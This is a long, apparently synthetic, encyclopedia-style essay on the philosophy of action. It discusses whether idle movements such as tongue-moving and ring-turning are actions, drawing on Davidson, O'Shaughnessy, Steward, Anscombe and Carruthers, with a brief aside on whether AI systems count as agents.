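# Sub-intentional acts, guidance and minimal agency: action between reflex and intention

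## The gap between reflexes and intentional actions

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having it happen to one. Its usual examples are things people do on purpose, such as signalling a turn or boarding a plane, but bodies also move in many other ways. Four cases show the range. A doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap and the lower leg kicks. A man reading a book runs his tongue along the back of his teeth without noticing. A spider walks across a table. A committee member raises an arm to vote.

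The knee jerk and the vote are easy to classify. The knee jerk is a reflex, a fixed bodily response to a stimulus that the individual does not control. The tap triggers it regardless of what the patient wants. The vote is an intentional action, something a person does on purpose and could normally explain by giving a reason or aim. If a colleague asks the committee member why she raised her arm, she can answer that she supports the motion.

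The tongue fits neither description. Nobody tapped it, its path is not fixed, and the man could stop moving it as soon as he noticed. But if asked why he was doing it, he will probably say he didn't know he was. The spider is hard to classify for a slightly different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its walk as a low-level kind of active doing, since the spider controls its own legs and moves them to get somewhere. Yet a spider can't give reasons, and it is doubtful that it has intentions in anything like the way a voter does.

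Much human behavior falls between reflexes and intentional actions. Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, quotes a list by the philosopher John Hyman that includes ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's posture to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, and smiling or scowling. Hyman counts these as things people do but need not intend. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, adds habitual, skilled and very fast actions, along with those that spring directly from emotion. He argues that philosophers overlook these because people explain such actions, including their own, so easily in terms of beliefs and desires that they mistake them for intentional ones. If he is right, a fluent answer to "why did you do that?" is weaker evidence of an intentional action than it seems.

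Part of the difficulty may come from starting with intentional actions such as voting. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. Not every tradition uses that model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* mentions the Daoist ideal of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", which on one reading is a way of acting that is neither involuntary nor aimed at a goal. On that reading, some of the best human action, and not only idle fidgeting, would be neither reflex nor intentional action.

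### Two questions inside the problem of action

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt posed the field's usual starting question in his 1978 paper "The Problem of Action". He wrote that the task is to explain how "what an agent does" differs from "what merely happens to him", or how the bodily movements a person makes differ from those that occur without the person making them.

Observing a movement more closely will not settle whether it is an action. Stephen Butterfill's *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* uses scenes from silent comedies to illustrate this. Someone can fall on purpose or by accident, and the fall itself need not reveal which. Good coordination is not a reliable sign of action either, since a person whom someone else swings on a rope may move in a highly coordinated way without acting. The verb "do" is also unreliable, because a person who sneezes, blushes or thrashes about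 in a seizure has in some thin sense done these things but has usually been passive throughout.

Bianchi argues that Frankfurt's sentence contains two contrasts. One is between acting and undergoing. When a drop of acid burns someone's skin, the acid acts and the person is passive. The other is between the whole individual and its parts. A person's bone marrow makes blood cells and the person does not, but it would be odd to say this happens *to* the person in the way the burn does. The person is merely inactive with respect to the marrow. Bianchi thinks philosophers tend to use "passive" for both conditions and so mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

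The hard cases are easier to handle if we separate whether a movement is active from whether it belongs to the whole agent or only to a part. A spider is passive when someone carries it across the table. It is clearly active when it walks, but it remains open whether the walking belongs to the spider or only to some mechanism in it. Likewise, no one is pushing the man's tongue, but it is unclear whether he moves it or it just moves in him, as his gut does. In the knee jerk, a muscle pulls the leg forward, so a part of the patient is active although the patient is not.

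Even inanimate things can be active, as fire is when it burns a log. Hyman defines an action as a substance's causing of a change, where "substance" means a thing as opposed to an event, and he accepts that this makes cyanide an agent. He therefore needs a separate account of what makes a movement the whole human being's, and he looks for it in how a person's cognitive and motor systems work together. Other theories need such an account too, whether or not their defenders recognize it. The movement must be what philosophers call individual-level, meaning that it belongs to the person, animal or system as a whole and not just to one of its parts.

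### The causal theory and the spilled coffee

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm once one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already given one kind of answer, that an action is a movement that comes from a desire or an act of will. The modern version is the causal theory of action, which holds that a movement is an action if and only if the agent's mental states, such as beliefs, desires or intentions, cause it in the right way. On this theory, the kick is not an action, because the hammer causes it. The committee member's vote is an action because her arm goes up as a result of her wish to see the motion pass and her belief that raising an arm counts as a vote for it.

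The theory owes its influence mostly to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers on the subject are collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In the earliest, from 1963, he describes a "primary reason", which combines a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it. Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action.

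Many philosophers of the time denied this. On their view, citing a reason makes an action intelligible by placing it in a pattern, without naming a cause. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Larry, who goes to the barber. He wants a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which he believes the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. For Davidson, the difference is that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for soda did not. Anyone who rejects causes has to explain in some other way what it means to act because of a reason. Some critics have tried to do this by asking what Larry would have done if the barber had sold no soda or cut no hair.

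So far this covers only what people do on purpose. Davidson extended it to the rest of action in a 1971 essay, "Agency", with the help of a cup of coffee. There are three ways in which it might be true that he spilled it:

- He means to spill the coffee, and does.
- He means to spill what is in his cup, which he takes to be tea. It is coffee. He did not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it was still his action.
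- Someone jiggles his hand. The coffee spills, and this is no action of his at all.

Davidson counts spilling coffee as an action when the person mistakes it for tea, but not when someone else jiggles the person's hand. In the first case, the person intentionally empties the cup, and emptying the cup is the same event as spilling the coffee. In the second, nothing the person is doing intentionally could be the spilling. Davidson therefore holds that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what the person did was intentional under some description. Hamlet, for example, intends to kill the man behind the curtain and has no intention of killing Polonius, but killing Polonius is his act because the man is Polonius. Mistakes such as misreading a sign are also actions by this criterion. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, in the strict sense, but a person who misreads one is intentionally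 reading.

For Davidson, then, unintentional actions are intentional actions described differently, not a further kind of movement between reflexes and intentional actions. Pears's *The Will and the Body*, a review of Brian O'Shaughnessy's *The Will* (1980), describes Davidson's method as a series of subtractions. It starts with all physical actions in the loosest sense and removes those with purely external causes, then the reflexes, then every movement whose internal cause is something other than a desire. The actions that remain are intentional.

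The tongue example challenges this step. By Davidson's criterion, if moving his tongue was an action, the man must have done it intentionally under some description. "Moving his tongue" does not work, because he had no idea that he was moving it, and "touching his teeth" or "fidgeting" seem no better. Perhaps there is a suitable description that nobody has thought of. If there isn't, either the movement was not an action or Davidson's criterion is wrong, and much of the dispute over a middle category is about which of these to accept.

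Davidson was not fully satisfied with the criterion himself. He noticed that whether an event is someone's action does not depend on how it is described, whereas whether it is intentional does. This suggested to him that agency is the simpler notion, yet he had explained it using the more complicated notion of intention. He looked for a mark of agency that did not rely on intention and tried causation. This worked for the consequences of what people do. For example, someone who poisons a man's grapefruit and thereby causes his death has killed him. But it did not help with the bodily movement that starts the chain, because no earlier act of the agent's causes that movement. In the introduction to the collection, Davidson admits that his request for an analysis of agency went unanswered.

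The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a standard conception, on which all action depends on intentional action, from a standard theory, which adds that an action is intentional because mental states cause it. One can accept the standard conception but reject the standard theory and explain intention without causes. The tongue example is a problem for the standard conception however one explains intention. The next difficulty concerns only the standard theory.

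### The climber who lets go

The causal theory requires mental states to cause a movement "in the right way", and Davidson's best-known example shows why it needs this condition. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This wish and this knowledge unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls.

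The climber meets the causal theorist's conditions for intentional action. He has a desire and a matching belief, and together they cause the very movement they gave him reason to make. But he never chose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain. Adding another mental state does not solve the problem. Even if the belief and desire first produced a further desire to loosen his hold here and now, that desire could also unnerve him and make him let go.

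The climber's case differs from another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Here the causal chain goes astray outside the gunman's body, after he has acted. He certainly fired the gun, and the only doubt is whether he killed his enemy intentionally. Requiring events to follow the agent's plan resolves that doubt, at least roughly. The climber's chain goes astray before he has acted at all, so there is no action whose consequences could be compared with a plan. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, groups the climber with people who have uncontrollable tics and classes both cases as reactive behavior. These people are aware of what their bodies are doing, and their own states of mind are among the causes, but they do not control the process.

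Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action. He still held that reasons are causes, and the example gives no grounds for denying it. The example counts against the more ambitious idea that action can be defined entirely in terms of mental states and causation, and Davidson doubted that anyone could supply such a definition.

Others have kept trying to rule out cases like the climber's. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, so an attack of nerves can't come between them. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, in different versions, require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not. Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look at what comes before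 a movement, because what matters is the agent's control over it while it is happening. Sensitivity and control during the movement are much more promising criteria than a longer list of prior states, because the unnerved climber's movement lacks them. They also don't obviously require the agent to have reasons, so they could apply to a spider adjusting its legs as it crosses uneven ground.

### Proposals for the middle ground

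"Minimal agency" is a neutral name for the least that something must have or do to count as acting at all, which the tongue and the spider might have and the knee jerk lacks. The proposals start from quite different ideas. O'Shaughnessy introduced sub-intentional acts, which are things a person does that are not intentional under any description, such as idly moving the tongue. Frankfurt proposed guidance, in which the agent is ready to correct an ongoing movement even if it never needs correcting. For Helen Steward, to act is to settle something, which means making something happen that was open until the time of acting. Tyler Burge's primitive agency is the functioning, coordinated behavior of a whole organism, which need not involve perception, representation or intention.

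Fred Dretske asks whether an individual's own history of learning explains why a certain kind of internal event now produces a certain kind of movement. Other philosophers and psychologists appeal to motor representations, which are states of the motor system that specify a movement or its outcome and control how the body carries it out.

The view opposed to all of these is that no middle category is needed, because each hard case is, on inspection, either an intentional action or not an action. Rigato takes this approach to everyday absent-mindedness. On this account, someone who turns left while driving and thinking about something else is acting, because the driver means to reach her destination and can say why she turned. A person who puts the house keys down without any awareness of doing so is not acting. Rigato places this behavior in the same class as that seen in anarchic hand syndrome,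 in which one of a patient's hands may unbutton a shirt while the other tries to button it.

People ask the same question about AI systems. The causal theory would make them agents only if they had the right mental states, and philosophers who think such states are real inner conditions, not just a useful way of predicting behavior, do not agree that AI systems have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that such systems may have a more basic kind of agency, though one account it discusses, by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, would count bacteria as agents but exclude AI systems because they have no metabolism.

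## O'Shaughnessy's sub-intentional acts and why he gave them up

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy introduced sub-intentional acts in 1980, in the first edition of *The Will*, his two-volume study of bodily action. Davidson's criterion excludes them. O'Shaughnessy devoted a chapter to them, which opens with what he called a preliminary proof that they are real. His examples include idle tongue movements and fidgeting fingers. According to Gallagher (2007), in *Body Language*, a review of a book by the philosopher Mark Rowlands, the person is unaware of such a movement and has no reason for it, and the movement serves no purpose connected with action. The last condition separates sub-intentional acts from what Rowlands calls pre-intentional acts, such as a pianist's finger movements in the middle of a piece, which help to carry out an intention.

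These conditions are all negative, and a heartbeat meets them all. To call the tongue movement an act, O'Shaughnessy also needed a positive account of action that did not involve intention, and he based it on trying.

### Trying without intending

O'Shaughnessy holds that trying, which he also calls striving, is present in every bodily action, however easy. People mostly say "try" when something is difficult or might fail, so nobody would remark that a healthy woman tried to pick up her cup, but on his view she did. He supports this partly with an argument from error, which usually goes like this. Suppose a patient doesn't know that her arm is paralyzed. A doctor asks her to raise it while her eyes are shut, and she believes that she has. Then she looks and finds it still lying on the bed. She did do something, and the natural description is that she tried. Since the episode seemed to her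 just like an ordinary arm-raising, she presumably tries in the ordinary case too, though others don't mention it then because there is no point.

The inference is open to doubt, since two events can seem the same to a person and still differ in kind. Davenport (2011), reviewing the second edition of *The Will*, also objects that people do not normally direct their efforts at small bodily movements. Someone typing a book review is trying to finish the review, not to move each finger in a particular way.

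O'Shaughnessy holds that when a person tries to open a door and succeeds, the trying can be the same event as pushing the door open. It is not an inner push that comes before the movement. He calls this a dual aspect theory because it treats a bodily action as a single event that is both psychological and physical. He also distinguishes trying from intending. Davenport reports that O'Shaughnessy illustrates the difference with unusual cases in which a person intends to try to move, so the intention comes first and causes the trying.

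Separating trying from intending allowed for sub-intentional acts, since trying might then occur without an intention. Something still has to cause the trying, and O'Shaughnessy proposes what he calls an act-desire, a desire to do something rather than a desire that something be the case. An urge to move the tongue could then lead directly to moving it, without an intention.

He also thought of the will as fairly primitive. H. D. Lewis, in *O'Shaughnessy on Mind and Body*, quotes his claim that people are aware of their own bodily tryings as they are of their sensations, immediately and without having to work them out. O'Shaughnessy puts bodily willing on the level of hunger and thirst, well below thought. He asks how a stray impulse to tap the left foot reaches the left foot when the person is deeply absorbed in something else. He answers that bodily feeling and a lasting image of one's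 own body supply the target without the help of concepts.

Act-desire also seems to explain why O'Shaughnessy refuses to call blinking an act. A person can blink on purpose, as a signal, but an ordinary blink happens because the eye is dry or something is flying toward it, and it requires no urge to act. The index of O'Shaughnessy's *The Will* lists "blinking and act-desire" beside his reasons for denying that a blink is an act.

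Laughter is a harder case because people do speak of wanting to laugh. O'Shaughnessy replies that this desire is not an act-desire. The word "do" in "a desire to do something" covers passive things as well as active ones, and he classes laughter, except stage laughter, as inactive and non-rational. On his view, then, an act requires the kind of desire that trying expresses, not just any desire or inner cause.

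### From the tongue to an act without an intention

In the 2008 edition, O'Shaughnessy still sets out the case for sub-intentional acts before rejecting it. He first considers weaker candidates, including actions done from mere inclination and very fast actions. A fast run on the piano is a poor example because the player intends to play the run, even if she has no separate intention for each note. He settles on tongue-moving as the most plausible case, and the argument from it has two steps.

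O'Shaughnessy first aims to show that the tongue movement is an activity and does not merely happen. In the glossary of *The Will*, O'Shaughnessy (2008) defines an activity as the active process whose continuation makes up an action. Listening, for example, is an activity, but hearing is not. To show that tongue-moving is an activity, he contrasts people's power over their limbs with their lack of immediate control over laughter. A man who notices his tongue moving can stop it at once, but someone in a fit of giggles often can't stop laughing.

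This fits O'Shaughnessy's more general test for whether a person has willed a bodily movement. He says the "ultimate court of appeal" is certain conditional statements, such as "if he decides at this instant to halt the movement, it halts". He relies on conditionals because nothing people find in their own minds can guarantee that they willed a movement. Idle tongue movements pass this test, unlike the knee jerk. O'Shaughnessy also brings in proprioception, the sense by which people feel the position and movement of their own bodies. The man's tongue is not a foreign object to him, even while he attends to his book.

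The second step is to show that the movement is not intentional under any description. One of O'Shaughnessy's own examples, driving while deep in conversation, provides a contrast with the tongue. When the driver's attention comes back to the road, he does not have to observe his hands to find out what he is doing. O'Shaughnessy writes of such moments, "I return to myself". The driver kept his purpose while his awareness lapsed, so his driving was intentional throughout. The man with the book has no such purpose. He may even be surprised to find his tongue moving, and O'Shaughnessy, following Wittgenstein, takes the absence of surprise to be a mark of voluntary movement. He explains this absence by the movement's origin in an intention. A person who intends a movement already knows about it, so surprise suggests that there was no intention.

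The first step is the weaker of the two. The man's ability to stop his tongue shows that he has power over it, but not that he was using that power before he noticed the movement. Similarly, people can hold their breath, but they usually breathe without using that ability. O'Shaughnessy can reply that an act-desire explains the tongue movement but not ordinary breathing. But then the argument depends on an urge that the man did not notice, and the main evidence for the urge is the movement it is supposed to explain.

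### The retraction

In the second edition of *The Will*, published in 2008, 28 years after the first, the chapter "The sub-intentional act" became "Sub-intentionality and the scope of the intention". The index now has the term in quotation marks, with an entry under it for "reasons for retracting theory of the existence of such actions". Another entry describes action as "invariably intentional under some description", which is Davidson's position. O'Shaughnessy did not accept this as a definition, however. According to Davenport, he objected that it already uses the notion of action it would have to explain.

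A few months before his death, O'Shaughnessy explained his changes by email to Davenport. On the new view, as Davenport describes it, idle humming and drumming one's fingers while talking involve a basic form of intention. The person goes along with an inclination, is faintly aware of the activity and can stop it at will. Such an intention needs no earlier decision and almost no attention. Davenport treats this as an apparent amendment to the first edition.

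The index entries for the chapter's last two pages point to three reasons for the change. One rests on O'Shaughnessy's distinction between self-conscious and unself-conscious cognition, which would allow a person to know what his tongue is doing without being aware that he knows it. He could then say "I didn't know I was doing it" sincerely and still be wrong. This weakens the original argument, which moved quickly from unawareness to the absence of intention. But a person can know about a movement without intending it. A patient can feel where his leg is going as a doctor bends it, and people can feel themselves breathe. O'Shaughnessy also grants that tongue-moving is sometimes "totally unawares", and he treats it as a special case. It is therefore doubtful that those episodes involve even the faint awareness he finds in humming.

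A second reason is that people sometimes have intentions without having made a decision, which is surely true. A driver who brakes for a child intends to stop the car, even though she did not deliberate or decide beforehand. So the fact that the man never decided to move his tongue does not prove that the movement was unintentional. This removes an argument for sub-intentional acts, but it gives no reason to think that the man did have an intention.

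The remaining reason, which is also the strongest, is about control. O'Shaughnessy describes intention as the agency of control over action and the will as "infinitely responsive to intention". As soon as the man notices his tongue moving, he can stop it or let it go on, and if he lets it go on, he is then moving it intentionally. The movement itself need not change at that moment, so one might think it odd if the same smooth movement were an act of a different kind a second earlier.

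It may be odd for a movement to become intentional partway through, but it isn't impossible. A man who wakes in a moving train and decides to stay on is traveling intentionally from then on, but we can't infer from his decision how he came to be on the train. Likewise, someone who notices his tongue moving and intends to let it continue need not have intended the movement before he noticed it. A person who notices her breathing can also take it over smoothly, and this does not make her earlier breaths intentional.

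A person may be wrong about why she made the earlier movement, which is a further reason not to judge it by what she thinks on noticing it. Carruthers describes someone who grinds coffee every morning. She first did it to get coffee, but now coming down into the kitchen is enough to make her reach for the pot, the grinder and the beans. If asked, she will still say that she wanted coffee and knew what making it required. Her answer may explain how the habit began but not what moved her this morning. Similarly, a man who notices that he has been humming and says that he was passing the time could be wrong.

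The retraction is therefore more convincing for some of the examples than for others. People who hum or drum their fingers often half know they are doing it and would not be surprised if someone mentioned it, so they may well have modest intentions. When someone moves their tongue without noticing at all, O'Shaughnessy's reasons show at most that an intention is possible.

Davenport worries that the new view stretches the concept of intention so that every action can have one. He suggests that distinguishing kinds of intention, some of which do not involve reflective awareness, might help. That would make the view more plausible, but a basic intention that requires no decision and hardly any attention is very close to what O'Shaughnessy called sub-intentional in 1980. The middle category would survive as a kind of intentional action, and defenders of the view would still have to explain how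 such acts differ from the committee member's vote.

The retraction also does not cover many other unintended acts. Hyman's list, which Bianchi quotes, includes the ducking, balancing and sleep-talking mentioned earlier, as well as verbal tics such as echolalia, the automatic repetition of other people's words. Ducking is often over before the person could decide to stop, and someone asleep can't notice that he is talking and then choose to go on. An argument from what people can do once they notice an act will not show that these acts are intentional. O'Shaughnessy would have to say that some of them are not actions. He says this of laughter, which Hyman counts as an action, and he would probably say it of sleep-talking, since he denies that unconscious people have bodily act-desires.

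Animals pose a problem for O'Shaughnessy's revised theory. He continued to hold that bodily willing occurs in all forms of animal life, including those without self-consciousness. Davenport asks whether a fish then moves its fins voluntarily but unintentionally. O'Shaughnessy could have said yes under his 1980 theory, but in the second edition he makes willing, act-desire and intention each essential to bodily action. He must therefore either credit the fish with intentions or accept that it wills its movements without acting. Both options are awkward, and the ease with which an impulse unconsciously moves a foot seems to fit the older theory better.

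### Steward's case for keeping the category

The year after the second edition appeared, the philosopher Helen Steward defended sub-intentional acts in a chapter called "Sub-intentional Actions and the Over-mentalization of Agency". They interested her partly because she thinks they show that theories of action require too much mental machinery.

Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, restates the argument with the examples of absent-mindedly scratching an itch and fiddling with one's jewelry. These movements are due to the person in the same way that a spider's walking is due to the spider, but the person does not intend them and may not even want to make them. If they are still actions, a theory that explains every action by an intention, or by a desire and a belief, leaves some actions out. What makes something an action must then be less mental than the causal theory supposes. According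 to Ingerslev (2020), in *Inhibited Intentionality*, Steward's 2009 chapter appeals instead to the agent's ability to do the thing or refrain from it.

Steward traces the mistake to dualism, from which philosophers have inherited the habit of equating what an agent brings about with what the agent's mind brings about. She suggests starting from the idea of a creature that *has* a body, as opposed to one that merely is a body. Such a creature probably needs some mental capacities, but it doesn't follow that a mental state plays a direct part every time the creature controls its body. Steward therefore only has to show that a creature with a mind can fiddle with a necklace without a mental state behind each movement, not that a mindless thing could do so.

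The itch is the less useful of her two examples because it gives a person an obvious reason to scratch. A causal theorist can plausibly say that a desire for relief caused the scratching. Fiddling with a necklace, her other example, has no such obvious point.

Steward's argument never relied on O'Shaughnessy's authority, so his change of mind does not refute it, but it does challenge the premise that the fiddler doesn't intend to fiddle. That premise is false if she has a basic intention of the kind O'Shaughnessy describes in 2008. This would help Davidson little, since he requires a primary reason and not just an intention. According to the index of O'Shaughnessy's *The Will*, an intention cannot be analyzed into a belief and a desire, so a faint intention to fiddle, with no reason behind it, would not meet Davidson's requirement. The charge of over-mentalization therefore still holds against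 theories that require reasons for every action, but it is less effective against a theory that requires only some intention, however slight.

Steward's larger difficulty is to say what makes the fiddling an action if no intention does. In a later book she proposed that such movements count as actions because the agent can bring them under direct control at a moment's notice. Christos Douskos objected that breathing would then count too, and Steward (2013), in *Responses*, agrees that the criterion fails. In *Agentially Controlled Action* (2023), Malte Hendrickx draws the general lesson that an agent can often override a movement controlled by a subsystem of the body, but that this ability alone does not make the movement the agent's action. Cohen (2015), in *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention*, goes further, arguing that an unattended foot-jiggle is not up to the agent at all,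 even if she could have prevented it.

Steward responds by comparing the hand tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease with absent-minded tapping to music. She no longer thinks the only difference is that the person can stop the tapping but not the tremor, because the tapping is already under control while it goes on. When someone fiddles with her jewelry, her fingers go to it rather than grasping at random, and they handle it quite finely. Afterward she may dimly remember parts of the fiddling, and not just because someone told her about it. Steward suggests that such movements have a kind of "meantness" that breathing and blinking lack, though it falls short of intention. She says she has not yet worked out the account.

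This brings her surprisingly close to O'Shaughnessy's 2008 view. Both now think idle movements involve a low grade of awareness, as well as control that the person is already exercising. He calls this combination an intention. She has some reason not to, because people usually expect someone who intends to do something to know they are doing it, and a person who is fiddling with something may honestly say they didn't realize. But "meantness" sounds like a mental notion too. If idle movements need it to count as actions, they are weaker evidence that agency doesn't require mental states than they seemed in 2009.

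Both proposals are hardest to apply to the case that started the dispute, in which a man's tongue moves while he reads. When someone's fingers go to a necklace, the movement at least has a target, and the person may remember something of it. The man may not remember moving his tongue at all, and it is hard to say what the movement is aimed at. If it is still something he does, that is more likely because of how he controls the movement than because of any awareness he has of it.

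## The case against a middle category

Even Steward finds it hard to say what makes idle movements actions, so perhaps there is no special class of actions to explain. Suppose a woman in a meeting turns the ring on her finger without noticing. A philosopher who rejects the middle category can argue that if something she wants or intends directs the turning, she is turning the ring intentionally. If nothing of the kind directs it, it is unclear why the turning is something she does and not just a movement of her fingers.

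A defender of sub-intentional acts has to show that an act is intentional under no description, which strengthens the dilemma, because rejecting four or five descriptions doesn't rule out the rest. In *Are there subintentional actions?*, Hornett (2024) discusses actions such as fiddling with one's hair or adjusting one's posture. He argues that the main argument for calling them sub-intentional is structurally flawed, and that two natural repairs fail. He adds that one of the main reasons for thinking these movements are actions is also a reason to doubt that they are sub-intentional. The ring example suggests how that could happen. The best evidence that the woman is turning the ring herself is how deftly her fingers handle it, but that deftness also makes her seem to be aiming at something.

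### Three ways to find an intention

Most causal theorists would rather show that the turning is intentional than deny that she does it. They can look for an unconscious desire, a standing intention, or a larger intentional activity that the turning is part of.

Psychologists have long linked touching one's own body or adornments with anxiety, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one study, people touched themselves more after listening to and discussing texts about leeches than texts about canaries. The researchers had assumed that the leech texts would make people more anxious. So perhaps the woman is nervous and unconsciously wants to calm down.

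Anxiety may well cause the turning, but it also causes sweating, which nobody does for a reason. Davidson's theory needs a desire and a belief that give the movement a point from her perspective, such as a wish to be calmer and a belief that turning the ring will help. The leech study gives no evidence of either. A causal theorist could settle for a bare desire to turn the ring, but like O'Shaughnessy's act-desire, it would be evident only in the movement. McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, complains that philosophers who find a desire behind every action use the word "desire" far too freely. Di Nucci (2011) makes a similar point about turning a door handle, changing gear or lighting a cigarette. The causal theorist will say that the smoker had the relevant desire and belief but was unaware of them. Di Nucci replies that causal theorists cannot prove this, because we can often make rational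 sense of what the smoker does without attributing that desire and belief to him.

Unconscious motives do exist. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley considers someone who sabotages a friendship without realizing it. The evidence for such a motive need not be a single movement, since the same motive could also explain forgotten birthdays and tactless remarks. Kelley counts the sabotage as an action but not as intentional, because she thinks nobody can do something intentionally while having no idea that they are doing it. If she is right, an unconscious aim behind the ring-turning would make it an action without making it intentional, which would place it in the middle category that the causal theorist is trying to eliminate. Kelley leaves open whether fidgeting, such as drumming one's fingers, is action at all, since that depends on whether subconscious aims explain it and whether those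 aims belong to the person.

A standing intention is more plausible for many routines. The American philosopher Michael Bratman counts policies as general intentions, so a driver with a policy of wearing a seat belt need not decide to buckle it each morning. In the lecture notes *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, Stephen Butterfill describes someone who wants to get fitter. She exercises whenever her alarm rings and gives herself a small reward. Eventually she just finds herself exercising, but her original intention still helps to explain why. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, defends the causal theory along these lines, arguing that most automatic behavior is intentional action, with an exception for naturally acquired habits.

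Turning a ring is almost certainly a habit of that kind, since hardly anyone adopts a policy of fiddling. As Butterfill points out, a habit can form whenever a reward follows an action in a particular setting. A person who eats chocolate after dinner as a rare treat may end up with a habit she never wanted. Habits can also outlast the intentions behind them. If the woman with the alarm now has a partner who sleeps late, she may still find herself exercising vigorously one morning, even though she is determined not to wake them. Likewise, the woman in the meeting may be turning her ring despite a standing intention not to. A causal theorist might reply that people who fiddle at least don't object to it, but that doesn't distinguish fiddling from breathing.

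The appeal to a larger activity works well for the pianist's finger movements but is much less convincing for the woman turning her ring. She is listening to a colleague, and turning the ring doesn't help her listen. Something isn't part of an activity just because it happens at the same time, or a sneeze during the meeting would be part of her listening too. One could instead look for intentions in smaller actions, such as pushing the ring with her thumb. Butterfill considers this approach for people who eat popcorn out of habit. They may not intend to eat it, but perhaps they intend to reach for and grasp it. He doubts that we need such intentions, because motor representations already account for reaching and grasping.

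If no intention can be found, the opponent of a middle category can say that the woman isn't acting. Rigato calls behavior "sub-actional" until the agent, by forming an intention, actively intervenes in the process that leads from her mental states to the movement. On this view, the woman starts to act when she notices the ring and keeps turning it.

The strongest case against a middle category combines these answers. Buckling a seat belt is intentional because the person has a policy of doing it, the pianist's finger movements are intentional because they are part of intentionally playing the piece, and turning the ring is not an action. This view doesn't have to posit a desire for every twitch. But a person may buckle the belt and turn the ring equally deftly, with equally little attention, and be able to stop either at once. The main difference may be that she made a resolution about seat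 belts twenty years ago, and it would be strange if that determined whether she is acting now.

### Anscombe's question

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a way to identify intentional actions without looking for a mental cause. On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", understood as a request for the agent's reason, applies to it.

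Anscombe's best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is operating a pump to send poisoned water into a house, and that he wants to kill the people inside because he thinks this will help bring about world peace. The answers show how his means fit his ends, and he knows this without having to observe himself. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge and describes it, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she means at least partly that the man's grasp of what he is doing makes his movement the action it is. Scholars disagree about whether she also thought that this knowledge produces the movement.

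The question can apply even when the person has no reason to give. Someone who replies "for no particular reason" has answered the question, much as "none" answers a question about how much money someone has. But someone who says "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question, and Anscombe concludes that the person was not doing it intentionally.

Some of her followers use this to account for actions that seem to lack the mental causes Davidson requires. A man buttoning his shirt out of habit knows that he is buttoning it, and that he is doing so to get dressed, even if he is thinking about something else and never formed an intention to do it. His knowledge is part of the buttoning and doesn't have to precede it. The same goes for automatic actions such as walking to the office. Spontaneous reactions, such as cheering a goal or suddenly getting up to pace the room, seem harder to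 explain this way because people don't usually do them as a means to anything. But a woman who is pacing takes each step in order to cross the room, so her steps are still means to an end. She also knows that she is pacing, even if she says she has no reason to.

Kalis and Ometto (2019) take a similar approach in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*. They start from the fact that familiar surroundings trigger habits directly, whatever the person's current goals, so even a useful habitual response can seem not to be done for a reason. They hold that an intentional action is behavior that makes sense to the agent as her own action.

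These accounts don't require a search for hidden desires, but they do require the agent to know what she is doing. If someone asks the woman why she is turning her ring and she says "No reason, I just like the feel of it", she may well have been turning it intentionally. But if she says "Was I?", Anscombe's test implies that she was not. It doesn't help that people may act for no particular reason, because this woman lacks knowledge as well as a purpose. An Anscombean can concede that people don't usually put their socks on in a certain order intentionally, since they do put on their socks intentionally. But there is no such simpler description under which the woman with the ring is acting intentionally.

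The test is also hard to apply to movements people barely notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that "I didn't realize" usually expresses a complete lack of awareness, so the reply rules out as intentional only those actions the person is completely unaware of. Faintly noticed fiddling could then still be intentional. Asking someone why she is turning her ring also tells her that she is turning it, so if she answers "no reason", she may be talking about a movement she noticed only because of the question.

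Animals can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?". She recognized this, but observed that people naturally ask why a cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking a bird. An onlooker can see that the crouching serves the stalking. For Anscombe, though, a human action is intentional partly because the agent knows what each step is for, and a cat cannot express such knowledge. A cat may have it anyway, but this is much harder to believe of a spider. An Anscombean can reasonably reply that the account was meant only for human action, but that still leaves the spider's walk as neither a reflex nor an intentional action.

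### Carruthers on explanations that come too easily

Anscombe's test relies on what people can say about their actions, which Carruthers thinks is a poor guide. He attributes people's explanations to a mentalizing faculty, also called theory of mind, which interprets behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. People apply it automatically to themselves as well as to others. When someone draws their attention to something they have done, they come up with a reason even if no reason played a part in it.

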